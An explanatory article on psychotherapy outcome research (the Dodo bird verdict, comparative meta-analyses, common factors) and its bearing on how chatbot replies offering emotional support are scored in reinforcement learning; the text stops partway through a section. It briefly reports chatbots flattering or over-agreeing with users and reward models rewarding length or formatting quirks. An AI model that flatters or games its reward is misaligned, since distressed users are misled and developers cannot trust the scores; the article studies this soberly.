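# Psychotherapy outcome research and the problem of rewarding good emotional support in AI

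## What does it mean to reward good emotional support, and why consult psychotherapy research?

Psychotherapy outcome research is the branch of clinical psychology that measures whether people get better after talking treatments and tries to work out why. It developed around human therapists, but the developers of widely used general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, now have reason to use its findings too. Developers train these chatbots partly by scoring a model's replies and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more common. Someone therefore has to decide which replies should score highly when a user is grieving or frightened.

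Many people write such messages, though surveys that ask broader questions report higher numbers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so the share among users is closer to one in five. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that share for all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study with a broader question. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it, as had almost half of users in severe distress. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported in Newsday, put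 the figure at 27% of Americans, but its category also included entertainment and romantic chat.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, worded the question slightly differently and put the share at 13.1%. Emergencies make up a small fraction of chatbot use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

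### How a score becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, raters read prompts with two candidate replies each and pick the better reply. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Finally, the first model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Each adjustment is tiny, but over thousands of batches they add up to a recognisable style of reply.

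The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies to it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first. The reward model gives reply $y$ the score $r(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number $z$ into a probability. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the gap between scores matters, so a single score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The data record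 which reply a rater preferred, but not why.

A rubric puts the reasons in writing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as a weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the reply being evaluated, $k$ is the number of criteria in the rubric for prompt $x$, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant in which faults have negative weights and a reply earns credit for each fault it avoids.

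At the scale of model training, another language model usually decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this LLM judge as a substitute for the automatic checks that open-ended fields lack. The judge can assess criteria one at a time, give one overall score using the whole rubric, or choose between two replies. Developers already use such judges for personal matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training on invented relationship dilemmas, in which Claude wrote two responses to each dilemma and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, flattered or over-agreed half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, but Anthropic could not attribute the drop to the new training because too much else had changed between versions.

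In mathematics and programming, the score can be more objective because a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the simplest rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. Lambert's contrasting example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which have no answer key, so a reader can only say which one they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a rater may favour a reply because it is longer or more confident.

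Emotional support falls between the sum and the goldfish poem. Whether the person is better off a month later is a matter of fact, so raters can be wrong in a way that readers of the poem cannot. But the outcome becomes clear only later, outside the conversation, and it also depends on everything else in the person's life. Nobody can see how the same person would have fared after a different reply.

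### One message, three replies

Suppose a person writes, "My partner left on Sunday. I always end up driving people away." The table shows three possible replies and how practitioners from three traditions might rank them (1 is best).

| Reply | Text | Person-centred | Cognitive | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (reflects the feeling) | "You've lost someone, and on top of the hurt you're blaming yourself for it." | 1 | 3 | 2 |
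| Q (questions the belief) | "You said 'always'. Is there anyone who has stayed, even when things were hard?" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| P (proposes a step) | "Pick one small thing for tomorrow, like a walk with a friend at noon, and text them tonight." | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A person-centred therapist believes that people find their own way forward when someone understands and accepts them. This therapist would rank reply R first because it offers that understanding, then Q because it at least leaves the person to do the thinking, and P last because it takes over. A cognitive therapist would focus on the word "always" and prefer Q, which tests it directly. P comes second because it might test the word in practice (the friend may well turn up), and R comes last because it leaves the word unchallenged. A behavioural therapist worries that the person will withdraw after the loss and feel worse for it, and so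 prefers P. R comes second because it keeps the person talking, and Q comes last because it invites a debate about the past. These rankings are illustrative, and many practitioners mix the traditions or would want to know more before choosing.

If each practitioner votes once on each pair, R beats Q two to one, Q beats P two to one, and P beats R two to one. Each reply wins three of its six votes, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes gives all three the same score, even though each practitioner has firm and defensible views. In a real reward model, accidental features could then determine which reply scores highest. Gunjal and colleagues list response length and formatting quirks among the features that such models pick up.

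A rubric avoids the deadlock by fixing in advance how much each quality counts. Suppose it gives a reply 1.0 for naming the feeling, 0.7 for examining the belief and 0.3 for offering a concrete step. R meets only the first criterion, Q only the second and P only the third, so they score 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 as shares of the total weight. Swapping the first and last weights reverses the order, so the ranking depends entirely on the choices of whoever set the weights. A reply that did all three would score 1.0 under either version, even if nobody would want to receive it.

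### Three things a score could stand for

One candidate for what to reward is expert approval. OpenAI recruited more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, whose work included writing ideal replies to mental health prompts and rating the safety of model replies. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark that scores replies against criteria written by physicians. Both evaluations tested whether replies matched what professionals endorse, and neither tracked how people did afterwards.

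User approval is much easier to collect, since many chat products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. By this standard, chatbots already do well. Of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had taken mental health advice from a chatbot, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter, and there is some evidence for that concern. In about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, Anthropic's automatic classifier found excessive agreement or praise in 9%, and in 25% of those about relationships. An earlier analysis by Anthropic found that people's tone grows more positive over the course of supportive conversations, but it measured their tone only during the conversation, not how they felt afterwards.

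The third target is later improvement, which therapy researchers call outcome. In *Psychotherapy Works*, Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024) include in it both less suffering or fewer symptoms and more well-being and personal strengths. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires before treatment, at the end and sometimes months afterwards.

The person's approval, clinicians' approval and the person's later improvement can differ for replies to the same message. A reply saying that the partner never deserved such a devoted person might well earn a thumbs-up, but most clinicians would disapprove, because it judges someone known only from one side of a quarrel. Reply Q could annoy the person and please the cognitive therapist, and over the following weeks it could either weaken the belief or do nothing. Reply R might satisfy both the person and a panel of clinicians but leave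 the person just as lonely a month later. Either kind of approval could still be a useful proxy for improvement, but only a study that measures both approval and improvement can show how good a proxy it is.

### The statistics in plain words

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them suggests that the treatment caused it. Researchers usually report the size of that difference as $d$, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 8 points, then $d = 0.25$ is a gap of 2 points. Flückiger and colleagues cite a value of about 0.25 as the threshold for a clinically relevant effect in anxiety and mood disorders, and admit that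 it is somewhat arbitrary. If scores are bell-shaped, a $d$ of 0.25 means that a random person from the better group does better than a random person from the other about 57 times in 100.

A correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Its square is the share of variance explained, or how much of the spread in one measure goes along with the other. Flückiger and colleagues report $r = 0.278$, or about 8% of variance explained, between outcome and the alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and methods. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of clients in the top half for alliance also finish in the top half for outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation does not show which of the two drives the other, or whether a third thing drives both.

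The 0.278 comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into a weighted average. This one pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 treatments. Pooling reduces the error from small samples, but it cannot remove a flaw that the studies share.

Two other statistics measure how closely raters agree. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items rather than from the raters. It is close to 1 when raters give similar scores and close to 0 when their scores have nothing in common. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

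OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, but correcting for chance matters a good deal. At 74% agreement, alpha, which makes that correction, would be about 0.48 if the clinicians judged half of all replies desirable. If they judged four in five desirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement and alpha would drop to about 0.19.

### Why therapy research, and how far it carries

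The disagreement over R, Q and P is much older than chatbots. Therapy researchers have spent decades assigning people to treatments from different traditions, often at random, and measuring their outcomes. No other field has as much evidence on whether the kinds of talk experts consider helpful actually help people. One of its best-known results is that credible therapies have similar average outcomes when compared head to head. For the table above, this means that a practitioner's confidence in one reply is weak evidence that it will help more.

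Psychotherapy is an imperfect analogy for AI emotional support because the research relates outcomes to a whole relationship, while a reward model usually scores one reply. Flückiger and colleagues define legitimate psychotherapy as treatment by someone with at least a master's degree that also meets two of several further criteria, such as following a manual or drawing on a psychological mechanism. They describe it as collaborative and fitted to the individual, and they hold that the general quality of the alliance matters more than any single session. A correlation between a months-long relationship and its result doesn't show which sentences helped. A therapist who starts badly can also repair the relationship the following week, but a chatbot may not get that chance because the user may never come back.

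Many users are also not patients. McBain and colleagues asked about feeling sad or nervous, not about diagnoses. Of the 184 young people in their analysis who had sought such advice from a chatbot, 54 had also talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Some of the rest may need care they are not getting, and Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Others are having a bad week, which in most cases will pass whatever anyone says. A symptom questionnaire would show these people improving after R, Q, P or no reply at all, so only a comparison group could separate the effect of the reply from the effect of time.

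## Do rival schools of therapy really get equal results?

Rival therapies get roughly equal results for depression, where researchers have run the most trials. The answer is less clear for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and phobias, and many specialists think some therapies work better than others for these conditions. Much of the disagreement is about what "equal" means. Average differences between credible therapies are small and hard to distinguish from no difference, but some people may still do much better with one therapy than with another.

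### How a Dodo got into psychology

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and practitioners of persuasion therapy (an early relative of cognitive therapy) could all point to patients who had recovered. Their explanations contradicted each other, so they could hardly all be right. Rosenzweig suspected that the patients had recovered because of something the treatments shared. He headed his paper with the Dodo's verdict on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." Sanders (2026) points out in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, that Rosenzweig had no outcome data and assumed equal success for the sake of argument.

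In 1975, Lester Luborsky and colleagues gathered trials that compared therapies, counted how many had a statistically significant winner, and found little evidence that one type of therapy beat another. They adopted the Dodo's line as their verdict, and the finding is still called the Dodo bird verdict. Counting winners is a poor method, though. Sanders cites an estimate that studies in clinical psychology miss a small true effect about four times in five, so we would expect most trials to have no winner even if therapies differed a little.

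In 1977, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass averaged results across studies instead of counting them, in one of the first meta-analyses, and reported negligible differences between broad classes of therapy. But they mostly worked out each therapy's effect from separate trials against a control group, so a therapy could look better because its researchers had picked easier problems or more sensitive questionnaires. Sanders also objects to how the 1980 book that grew out of this work classified therapies. It put cognitive therapy in a "verbal" group with psychodynamic therapy and apart from behaviour therapy, its closest relative.

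### The 1997 meta-analysis

Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) tried to compare therapies more fairly in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*. They searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 and kept only trials that compared therapies directly, so that both groups had the same kind of problem and filled in the same questionnaires.

They also kept only "bona fide" therapies, which roughly means treatments that someone seriously intended to work. The criteria resemble Flückiger and colleagues' definition of legitimate psychotherapy. The therapist needed at least a master's degree, and the treatment had to meet two of four further conditions, which here included citing an established approach and naming the active ingredients with sources. The therapist also had to build a relationship with the client and adapt the treatment to that person. The problem had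 to be one that people might plausibly take to a therapist, which excluded, for example, learning to keep a hand in cold water for longer. Placebo treatments and tape-recorded instructions were excluded too. These criteria matter because researchers sometimes compare a favoured therapy with a weak one. In one earlier meta-analysis, the reviewers conceded that 8 of their 13 psychodynamic and humanistic studies had used something close to a straw man.

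The next problem was the direction of each difference. If cognitive therapy beats relaxation by 0.3, the result is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on which treatment comes first in the subtraction. Wampold and colleagues let chance decide the sign. The average then lands near zero whatever the truth is, so it carries no information, but the spread around zero does. If all the therapies are equally effective, the observed differences are only sampling noise, and statisticians can predict how much noise trials of a given size produce. If some pairs really differ, too many results will lie far from zero on both sides. The test statistic is

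$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(d_i - \bar{d})^2}{\hat\sigma^2(d_i)}$$

where $k$ is the number of comparisons, $d_i$ is the difference found in comparison $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the weighted average of all the differences, and $\hat\sigma^2(d_i)$ is the variance that sampling noise alone would give $d_i$. When noise is the only source of spread, each term averages about 1 and $Q$ comes out near $k-1$. With 277 comparisons, that means about 276. Wampold and colleagues got 241, slightly less spread than noise alone would usually produce ($p = .94$).

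They then treated every difference as positive and averaged again. The new average stayed below 0.21 in every version of the data. It is an upper bound on the typical true difference, because random noise also counts as positive and inflates it. If every trial had 30 clients per group and all therapies were exactly equal, the average on a single questionnaire would still be about 0.21. For comparison, earlier meta-analyses had put the effect of therapy over no treatment at 0.82.

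Critics noted that most of these comparisons were between two forms of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and such similar treatments would be expected to produce similar results. Wampold and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by having six experienced counselling psychologists rate how similar each pair of treatments was. Dissimilar pairs showed no larger differences in outcome than similar ones. Later trials, which presumably used better methods, also showed no larger differences than early ones.

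The team cautioned that the result covered only therapies that researchers had chosen to test, that some disorders, perhaps including OCD, might respond to fewer treatments, and that the therapies were not interchangeable for every patient. Wampold later wrote in *The Old World* that he never claimed the meta-analysis proved that common factors explain why therapy works.

### Later and larger tests

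*Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* (Barth, Munder and colleagues, 2013) pooled 198 randomised trials with 15,118 patients. Only 63 of the trials compared two therapies with each other. The rest compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or a placebo. The paper combined them all in a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect comparisons to the direct ones. If one therapy beats the waiting list by 0.8 and another beats it by 0.7, the first should beat the second by about 0.1, provided the two sets of trials are otherwise alike.

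All seven therapies beat the waiting list, by between 0.62 and 0.92. Only one of the 21 comparisons between therapies showed a statistically significant difference. Interpersonal therapy, which concentrates on problems in the patient's relationships, beat supportive counselling by 0.30. Supportive counselling here meant unstructured talk in which the therapist offers empathy and helps people air their feelings, with no further technique. When Barth and colleagues looked only at trials with at least 50 patients per group, the estimated difference grew to 0.45, but with just 36 trials left it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

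Braun, Gregor and Tran (2013), in *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches*, applied the bona fide rule to 53 trials that directly compared therapies, with 3,965 patients in total. CBT, psychodynamic therapy, interpersonal therapy and behavioural activation (which helps people schedule rewarding activities) did equally well. Supportive therapies did somewhat worse on some measures. The odds of remission with supportive therapy were 0.65 times those with other treatments, so if half the patients in other treatments reached remission, about 39% would with supportive therapy.

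That deficit is not robust. Therapies that drew on Carl Rogers, the founder of the person-centred school, trailed by 0.26 on patients' own ratings, but correcting for probable unpublished trials reduced the gap to 0.13, which was no longer significant. In head-to-head trials against CBT alone, supportive therapies trailed by only 0.05 on the same ratings. At follow-up, Braun and colleagues found no significant differences between any of the treatments.

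In 2021, the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers and colleagues repeated the exercise with more data, analysing 331 depression trials with 34,285 patients. They found no significant differences between seven types of therapy, including CBT, psychodynamic therapy and life review, in which people look back over their lives, as Healio reported in *Certain psychotherapies offer effective longterm treatment for adult depression* (2021). Non-directive supportive counselling was again the exception, doing worse than the others. The collection had grown to 562 trials and 66,361 patients by 2023, according to *Five decades of research on psychological treatments of depression* (2023).

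These depression studies agree, but they are not independent, because Barth's team, which included Cuijpers, and Braun's team both drew on the trial database that Cuijpers and colleagues had built. Sanders also notes that the Cuijpers group's newest meta-analyses across several disorders compare therapies with control groups rather than with each other, so they provide little evidence about which therapy is better.

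Sanders's own meta-analysis covers many disorders but includes only direct comparisons, from randomised trials that ran between 1980 and 2021 and enrolled people with a diagnosis. Using the random-sign method, he got the opposite result to the 1997 study. $Q$ was about 2,517, compared with the 158 expected from noise alone, and removing the six most extreme trials did not change the conclusion. An earlier replication by Marcus and colleagues (2014) may partly explain the contrast. They found excess spread on measures of the disorder being treated but none on secondary measures. Wampold and colleagues had averaged all of a trial's measures together, which dilutes any difference confined to the main symptoms.

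Some treatments do seem to work better than others. When Sanders compared CBT with all other treatments, CBT led by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, which means a random CBT client would do better than a random client from another school about 54 times in 100. The lead was 0.19 on the main symptoms at the end of treatment, but on general measures such as overall wellbeing it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

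Sanders compares the 0.15 with the average difference between one form of CBT and another, which was 0.24, and concludes that the choice of school matters no more than the choice of treatment within a school. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.24 counts every difference as positive, while results for and against CBT partly cancel out in the 0.15. If every difference is counted as positive in both cases, treatments from the same school differ by 0.24 on average and treatments from different schools by 0.28, a gap that chance could easily produce. Sanders's conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weak, since he rated 88% of the trials at high risk of bias.

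### The case against equivalence

*The Dodo Bird Verdict* (2009), a commentary on thirty years of meta-analyses, observed that most had supported the view that rival therapies work equally well, and that many therapists still did not believe it. Those therapists have some reason for doubt.

Depression may be the condition in which therapies differ least. After adjusting for other influences, Sanders found that treatments differed by about 0.14 more in trials of anxiety disorders, and also of trauma disorders, than in trials of depression. Without those adjustments, the comparison between disorders was not significant. He also lists 53 meta-analyses of direct comparisons published between 1997 and 2025. About a third supported equivalence and about 55% rejected it, mostly within a single disorder. The question doesn't look settled, though this tally of verdicts has the same weakness as Luborsky's,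 and many of the meta-analyses share trials.

In PTSD, the dispute is about trauma-focused therapies, in which people work directly on the memory of the trauma. Benish and colleagues (2008) pooled trials of bona fide PTSD treatments and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Tran and Gregor (2016) compared trauma-focused therapies with therapies that don't work on the memory, and concluded that the two groups were not equally effective.

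Exposure, in which people deliberately face what they fear, is the leading candidate for a specific ingredient in treating phobias and OCD. In OCD, they also hold back from the ritual that usually relieves the fear. In 1982, Shapiro and Shapiro found that behaviour therapies had their largest effects on phobias and physical habits. The OCD evidence is harder to interpret because the comparisons are narrow. The OCD trials in the 1997 meta-analysis included comparisons of cognitive therapy with exposure, and of exposure in imagination with exposure in real life. We can't infer from a tie between two such treatments whether psychodynamic therapy would do as well.

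Defenders of equivalence reply that with so many disorders and questionnaires, some therapies will beat others by chance. Wampold and colleagues made this point about single trials, and it is fair, but it is weaker when the same kind of treatment keeps winning in the same disorder and there is a plausible reason why it should. For OCD and phobias, it seems sensible to treat exposure as the default until another school has matched it in direct trials, because a lack of comparisons is not evidence that the treatments work equally well.

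Many researchers test a therapy that they invented, teach or practise. Because of this allegiance, they may train its therapists better or choose a weak version of the rival therapy. In 1990 Robinson and colleagues found that cognitive therapy for depression outperformed a mixed group of "verbal" therapies by an effect size of 0.47, but this advantage disappeared once they took researcher allegiance into account.

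Researchers' allegiance to a therapy is usually cited in support of equivalence, since it tends to create differences where none exist. Wampold and colleagues reasoned that it made their test stricter, because they found that differences between therapies varied no more than chance would predict, even though allegiance should have added variation. How much allegiance matters today is uncertain. Braun and colleagues found no link between allegiance and results in depression trials, and Sanders found a small, inconsistent effect. Adjusting for allegiance could also remove a real advantage, since some researchers favour a therapy because they have seen it work.

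Supportive therapy most often has the worse result in these comparisons, and it is also the treatment researchers most often include as a weak control. Barth and colleagues warn that researchers in many trials never intended it to be therapeutic, and for that reason do not dismiss it. Braun and colleagues excluded such controls and still found lower remission with supportive therapy, so weak versions cannot fully explain its worse results.

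The bona fide rule also excludes many therapies that were likely to do worse, which makes equal results among the rest less surprising. Even when therapies are well matched, researchers can disagree about whether the comparison was fair. In a 1991 trial of marital therapy, 3% of couples had divorced four years after an insight-oriented treatment, compared with 38% after a behavioural one. The behavioural therapist Neil Jacobson objected that the insight-oriented manual allowed its therapists to use clinical sensitivity that the behavioural manual did not mention.

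Finding no difference between two treatments does not show that they are equal. The median treatment group in Barth and colleagues' trials had 23 patients. With two groups of that size, the margin of error on $d$ is about ±0.58, so a single trial could easily miss a difference that patients would notice. Pooling the trials narrows the margin, but perhaps not enough. To show that two treatments are equal, researchers must first decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then show that every plausible value falls within that limit.

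Suppose we set the limit at 0.25, which Flückiger and colleagues cite as the threshold for a clinically relevant effect. The table applies this limit to Barth and colleagues' estimates for CBT. Positive numbers favour CBT, and each range has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model.

| CBT compared with | Estimated difference | 95% range | Inside ±0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
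| Supportive counselling | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.33 | No |
| Social skills training | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.67 | No |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 0.06 | −0.22 to 0.33 | No |
| Problem-solving therapy | 0.04 | −0.17 to 0.25 | Just |
| Behavioural activation | −0.02 | −0.29 to 0.25 | No |
| Interpersonal therapy | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.07 | No |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, but only one pair passes the test for equality, and it barely passes. Wampold and colleagues can reply that their $Q$ fell below its expected value, whereas hidden differences usually raise it. That is good evidence against large differences between therapies in general, but it cannot establish that any particular pair is equal.

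### What this means for scoring replies

The practitioners in the first section ranked three replies to the same message, and each preferred the reply closest to their own school. The trials give little reason to always reward one school's replies over the others'. The evidence for such a preference is strongest for CBT, but its average lead of 0.15 comes from whole courses of treatment. Nobody has shown that a cognitive-sounding reply has the same lead over a reflective one.

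Even a small difference between therapies could matter across millions of chatbot users. Sanders calculates that a true advantage of 0.20 would mean one extra person with a better result for about every nine who received the better treatment. But research has not established that such an advantage exists, or that it would carry over from a course of therapy to a chat. The weaker results for supportive counselling also deserve attention at this scale, because many chatbot replies consist of little besides empathy. Those results are a reason not to give reflection the whole score, but they are not strong enough to justify penalising it.

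A reward could still favour a particular approach for a particular problem. There is a stronger case for drawing on exposure therapy when someone describes hours of compulsive checking than for drawing on any one school when someone has just lost a partner. Such a reward would favour a treatment where there is evidence for it, without assuming that one school is better in general.

The finding of equal results applies only to bona fide therapies, which were good-faith professional treatments given by therapists with a master's degree. The trials did not test chatbots, or replies that flatter the user, blame the absent partner or recommend an invented technique, so they don't measure how much worse careless or harmful help would be.

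Equal average results also don't mean that each person would do equally well with either treatment. In a hypothetical trial of 100 clients, half respond better to treatment X and half to treatment Y. The table shows how many points each group improves on a depression questionnaire.

| Clients | With treatment X | With treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 who suit X | 8 points | 4 points |
| The 50 who suit Y | 4 points | 8 points |
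| All 100, on average | 6 points | 6 points |

In a trial that assigned these people at random, X and Y would tie exactly, each with an average improvement of 6 points. Yet the choice of treatment changes each person's improvement by 4 points, which is $d = 0.5$ with a standard deviation of 8. Giving each person the treatment that suits them would raise the average to 8 points. A reward that always favored X would look harmless in the averages, but half the users would get only half the benefit they could have had.

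Some patients may do better with one therapy than another. Wampold and colleagues describe a trial with depressed people caring for a relative, in which CBT worked best for long-term carers and psychodynamic therapy for those who had started more recently. But reliable matches of this kind are rare. Braun and colleagues checked more than 25 characteristics of patients, treatments and studies, and the few that seemed to matter were often correlated with one another. For example, longer sessions appeared to favour CBT, but they were also more often group sessions. Healio quotes Cuijpers and colleagues as hoping that more detailed descriptions of patients will eventually allow better matching. They suggest that, until then, patients' preferences and the availability of each therapy may matter more in choosing between therapies. A chatbot can at least ask users what kind of help they prefer,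 though that kind may not work better for them.

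## If the schools tie, what makes therapy work?

Nobody knows yet. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that no one had shown how therapy causes improvement. There are two main explanations for the rough tie between schools. One is that therapies help mostly through common factors, the features nearly all of them share. The other is that each school has specific ingredients that work in their own way and happen to produce similar average results. Neither explanation supports a simple rule for choosing among the replies in the first section, such as favouring R, which reflects the person's feelings, if common factors matter most, or Q or P, which use techniques, if specific ingredients do.

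### The common-factors account

In 1936, Rosenzweig suggested that the shared factors might include catharsis (the release of pent-up emotion) and the therapist's personality. In his 1961 book *Persuasion and Healing*, Jerome Frank proposed four: a working relationship, a setting that people associate with healing, a credible explanation of the problem, and a structured procedure or ritual.

The most developed version today is Wampold's contextual model. Client and therapist must first form a basic bond. Giotakos (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, notes that more clients seem to quit after the first session than at any other point. Once a bond exists, therapy helps in three ways:

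- **The real relationship.** The client spends time with someone genuine who understands and cares, which may be healing in itself, especially for people with few good relationships.
- **Expectation.** The therapist offers a believable explanation of the problem and a way to deal with it, which gives the client hope.
- **Healthy actions.** The techniques lead the client to do something beneficial, such as seeing friends or thinking less harshly.

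Wampold contrasts this with a "medical model", in which a technique works by repairing a particular fault, as an antibiotic kills bacteria. Suppose a cognitive therapist questions the belief "I always end up driving people away". In the medical model, the client improves because the belief was causing the distress and the therapist corrected it. In the contextual model, the client improves because they trust the therapist, find the explanation convincing and perhaps ring a friend. Another therapist with a different explanation might also have led them to ring that friend.

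In the contextual model, therapy involves more than kindness. Techniques also create hope and prompt clients to act, though many different techniques could do both.

### The specific-ingredients account

The rival account, which Cuijpers and colleagues sum up with the proverb that many roads lead to Rome, is that cognitive therapy works by changing thoughts and behavioural therapy works by changing what people do. On this account, their results are similar because depression affects thinking, behaviour and relationships, and an improvement in one can spread to the others. Someone who stops believing that everyone leaves may start accepting invitations, and accepting invitations may also weaken that belief.

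Both accounts predict equal results, so equal results can't settle the debate. Wampold accepts this, though he thinks they make common factors a more plausible explanation.

A better test is whether a therapy changes what its theory predicts. If cognitive therapy works in its own way, it should reduce distorted thinking more than other treatments do. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a 2015 meta-analysis of 26 studies in which CBT reduced such thinking no more than other therapies or antidepressants did, except on one questionnaire. Distorted thinking may be just another symptom that fades as people recover, or changing it may be essential and several treatments may achieve this. A later meta-analysis of 36 studies gives more support to the idea that CBT works in its own way, because CBT reduced repetitive negative thinking more than treatments such as counselling and antidepressants did.

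### Taking therapies apart

Component studies test techniques more directly. Researchers remove one technique from a therapy (a dismantling study) or add one (an additive study), then randomly assign people to the original or the changed version. If the outcomes differ, the technique caused the difference.

*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a famous trial in which Neil Jacobson and colleagues assigned depressed patients to one of three treatments, with 50 patients in each. One group received only behavioural activation. A second also learned to challenge negative thoughts, and the third received full CBT, which adds work on deeper beliefs. The groups improved about equally, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation was enough on its own.

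The trial could not show that, because every group received behavioural activation and there was no way to measure what it contributed. The trial could test whether challenging thoughts adds anything to behavioural activation, but not whether it works on its own. The groups were also small. Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that detecting the smallest difference that matters in depression, about $d = 0.24$, requires 274 people per group. With 50 per group, a trial would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five.

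Cuijpers and colleagues describe three attempts to pool component studies:

| Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|
| 27 studies (2001) | No significant effect of specific components |
| 66 studies (2013) | No significant loss from removing a component, but a small gain from adding one |
| 16 studies of depression (2019) | Full treatments better by 0.21 than versions with a component removed |

These results slightly favour specific ingredients, but the evidence is weak. No study in the 2019 analysis had more than 19% of the participants it needed to detect a component's effect, and only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias. Pooling the studies increases the sample size, but it also averages useful components with useless ones. Three of the depression studies added behavioural activation to thought-challenging, and it helped, but an average over all components could hide that benefit.

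Watkins and Newbold recommend factorial trials, which vary several techniques independently. Jacobson's three techniques have eight possible combinations, counting the one with none of them, and his trial tested three. If researchers tested all eight, they could compare everyone who received behavioural activation with everyone who did not, and do the same for the other two techniques. They could also see whether two techniques work better together.

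Larger trials have begun to test CBT skills separately. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025) did this among adults in Japan whose symptoms fell short of a diagnosis. Over six weeks, depression fell by 0.16 to 0.67 standard deviations more than in control conditions. The app was self-guided, so a bond with a therapist cannot explain the benefit. But hope might explain some of it, because an app that teaches a skill also gives people a reason to expect improvement and something to do.

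### Comparing therapy with kind attention

Researchers can also compare a therapy with a control treatment that offers time and sympathy but no special technique. In theory, the control supplies the common factors, so any extra benefit of the therapy comes from its specific ingredients.

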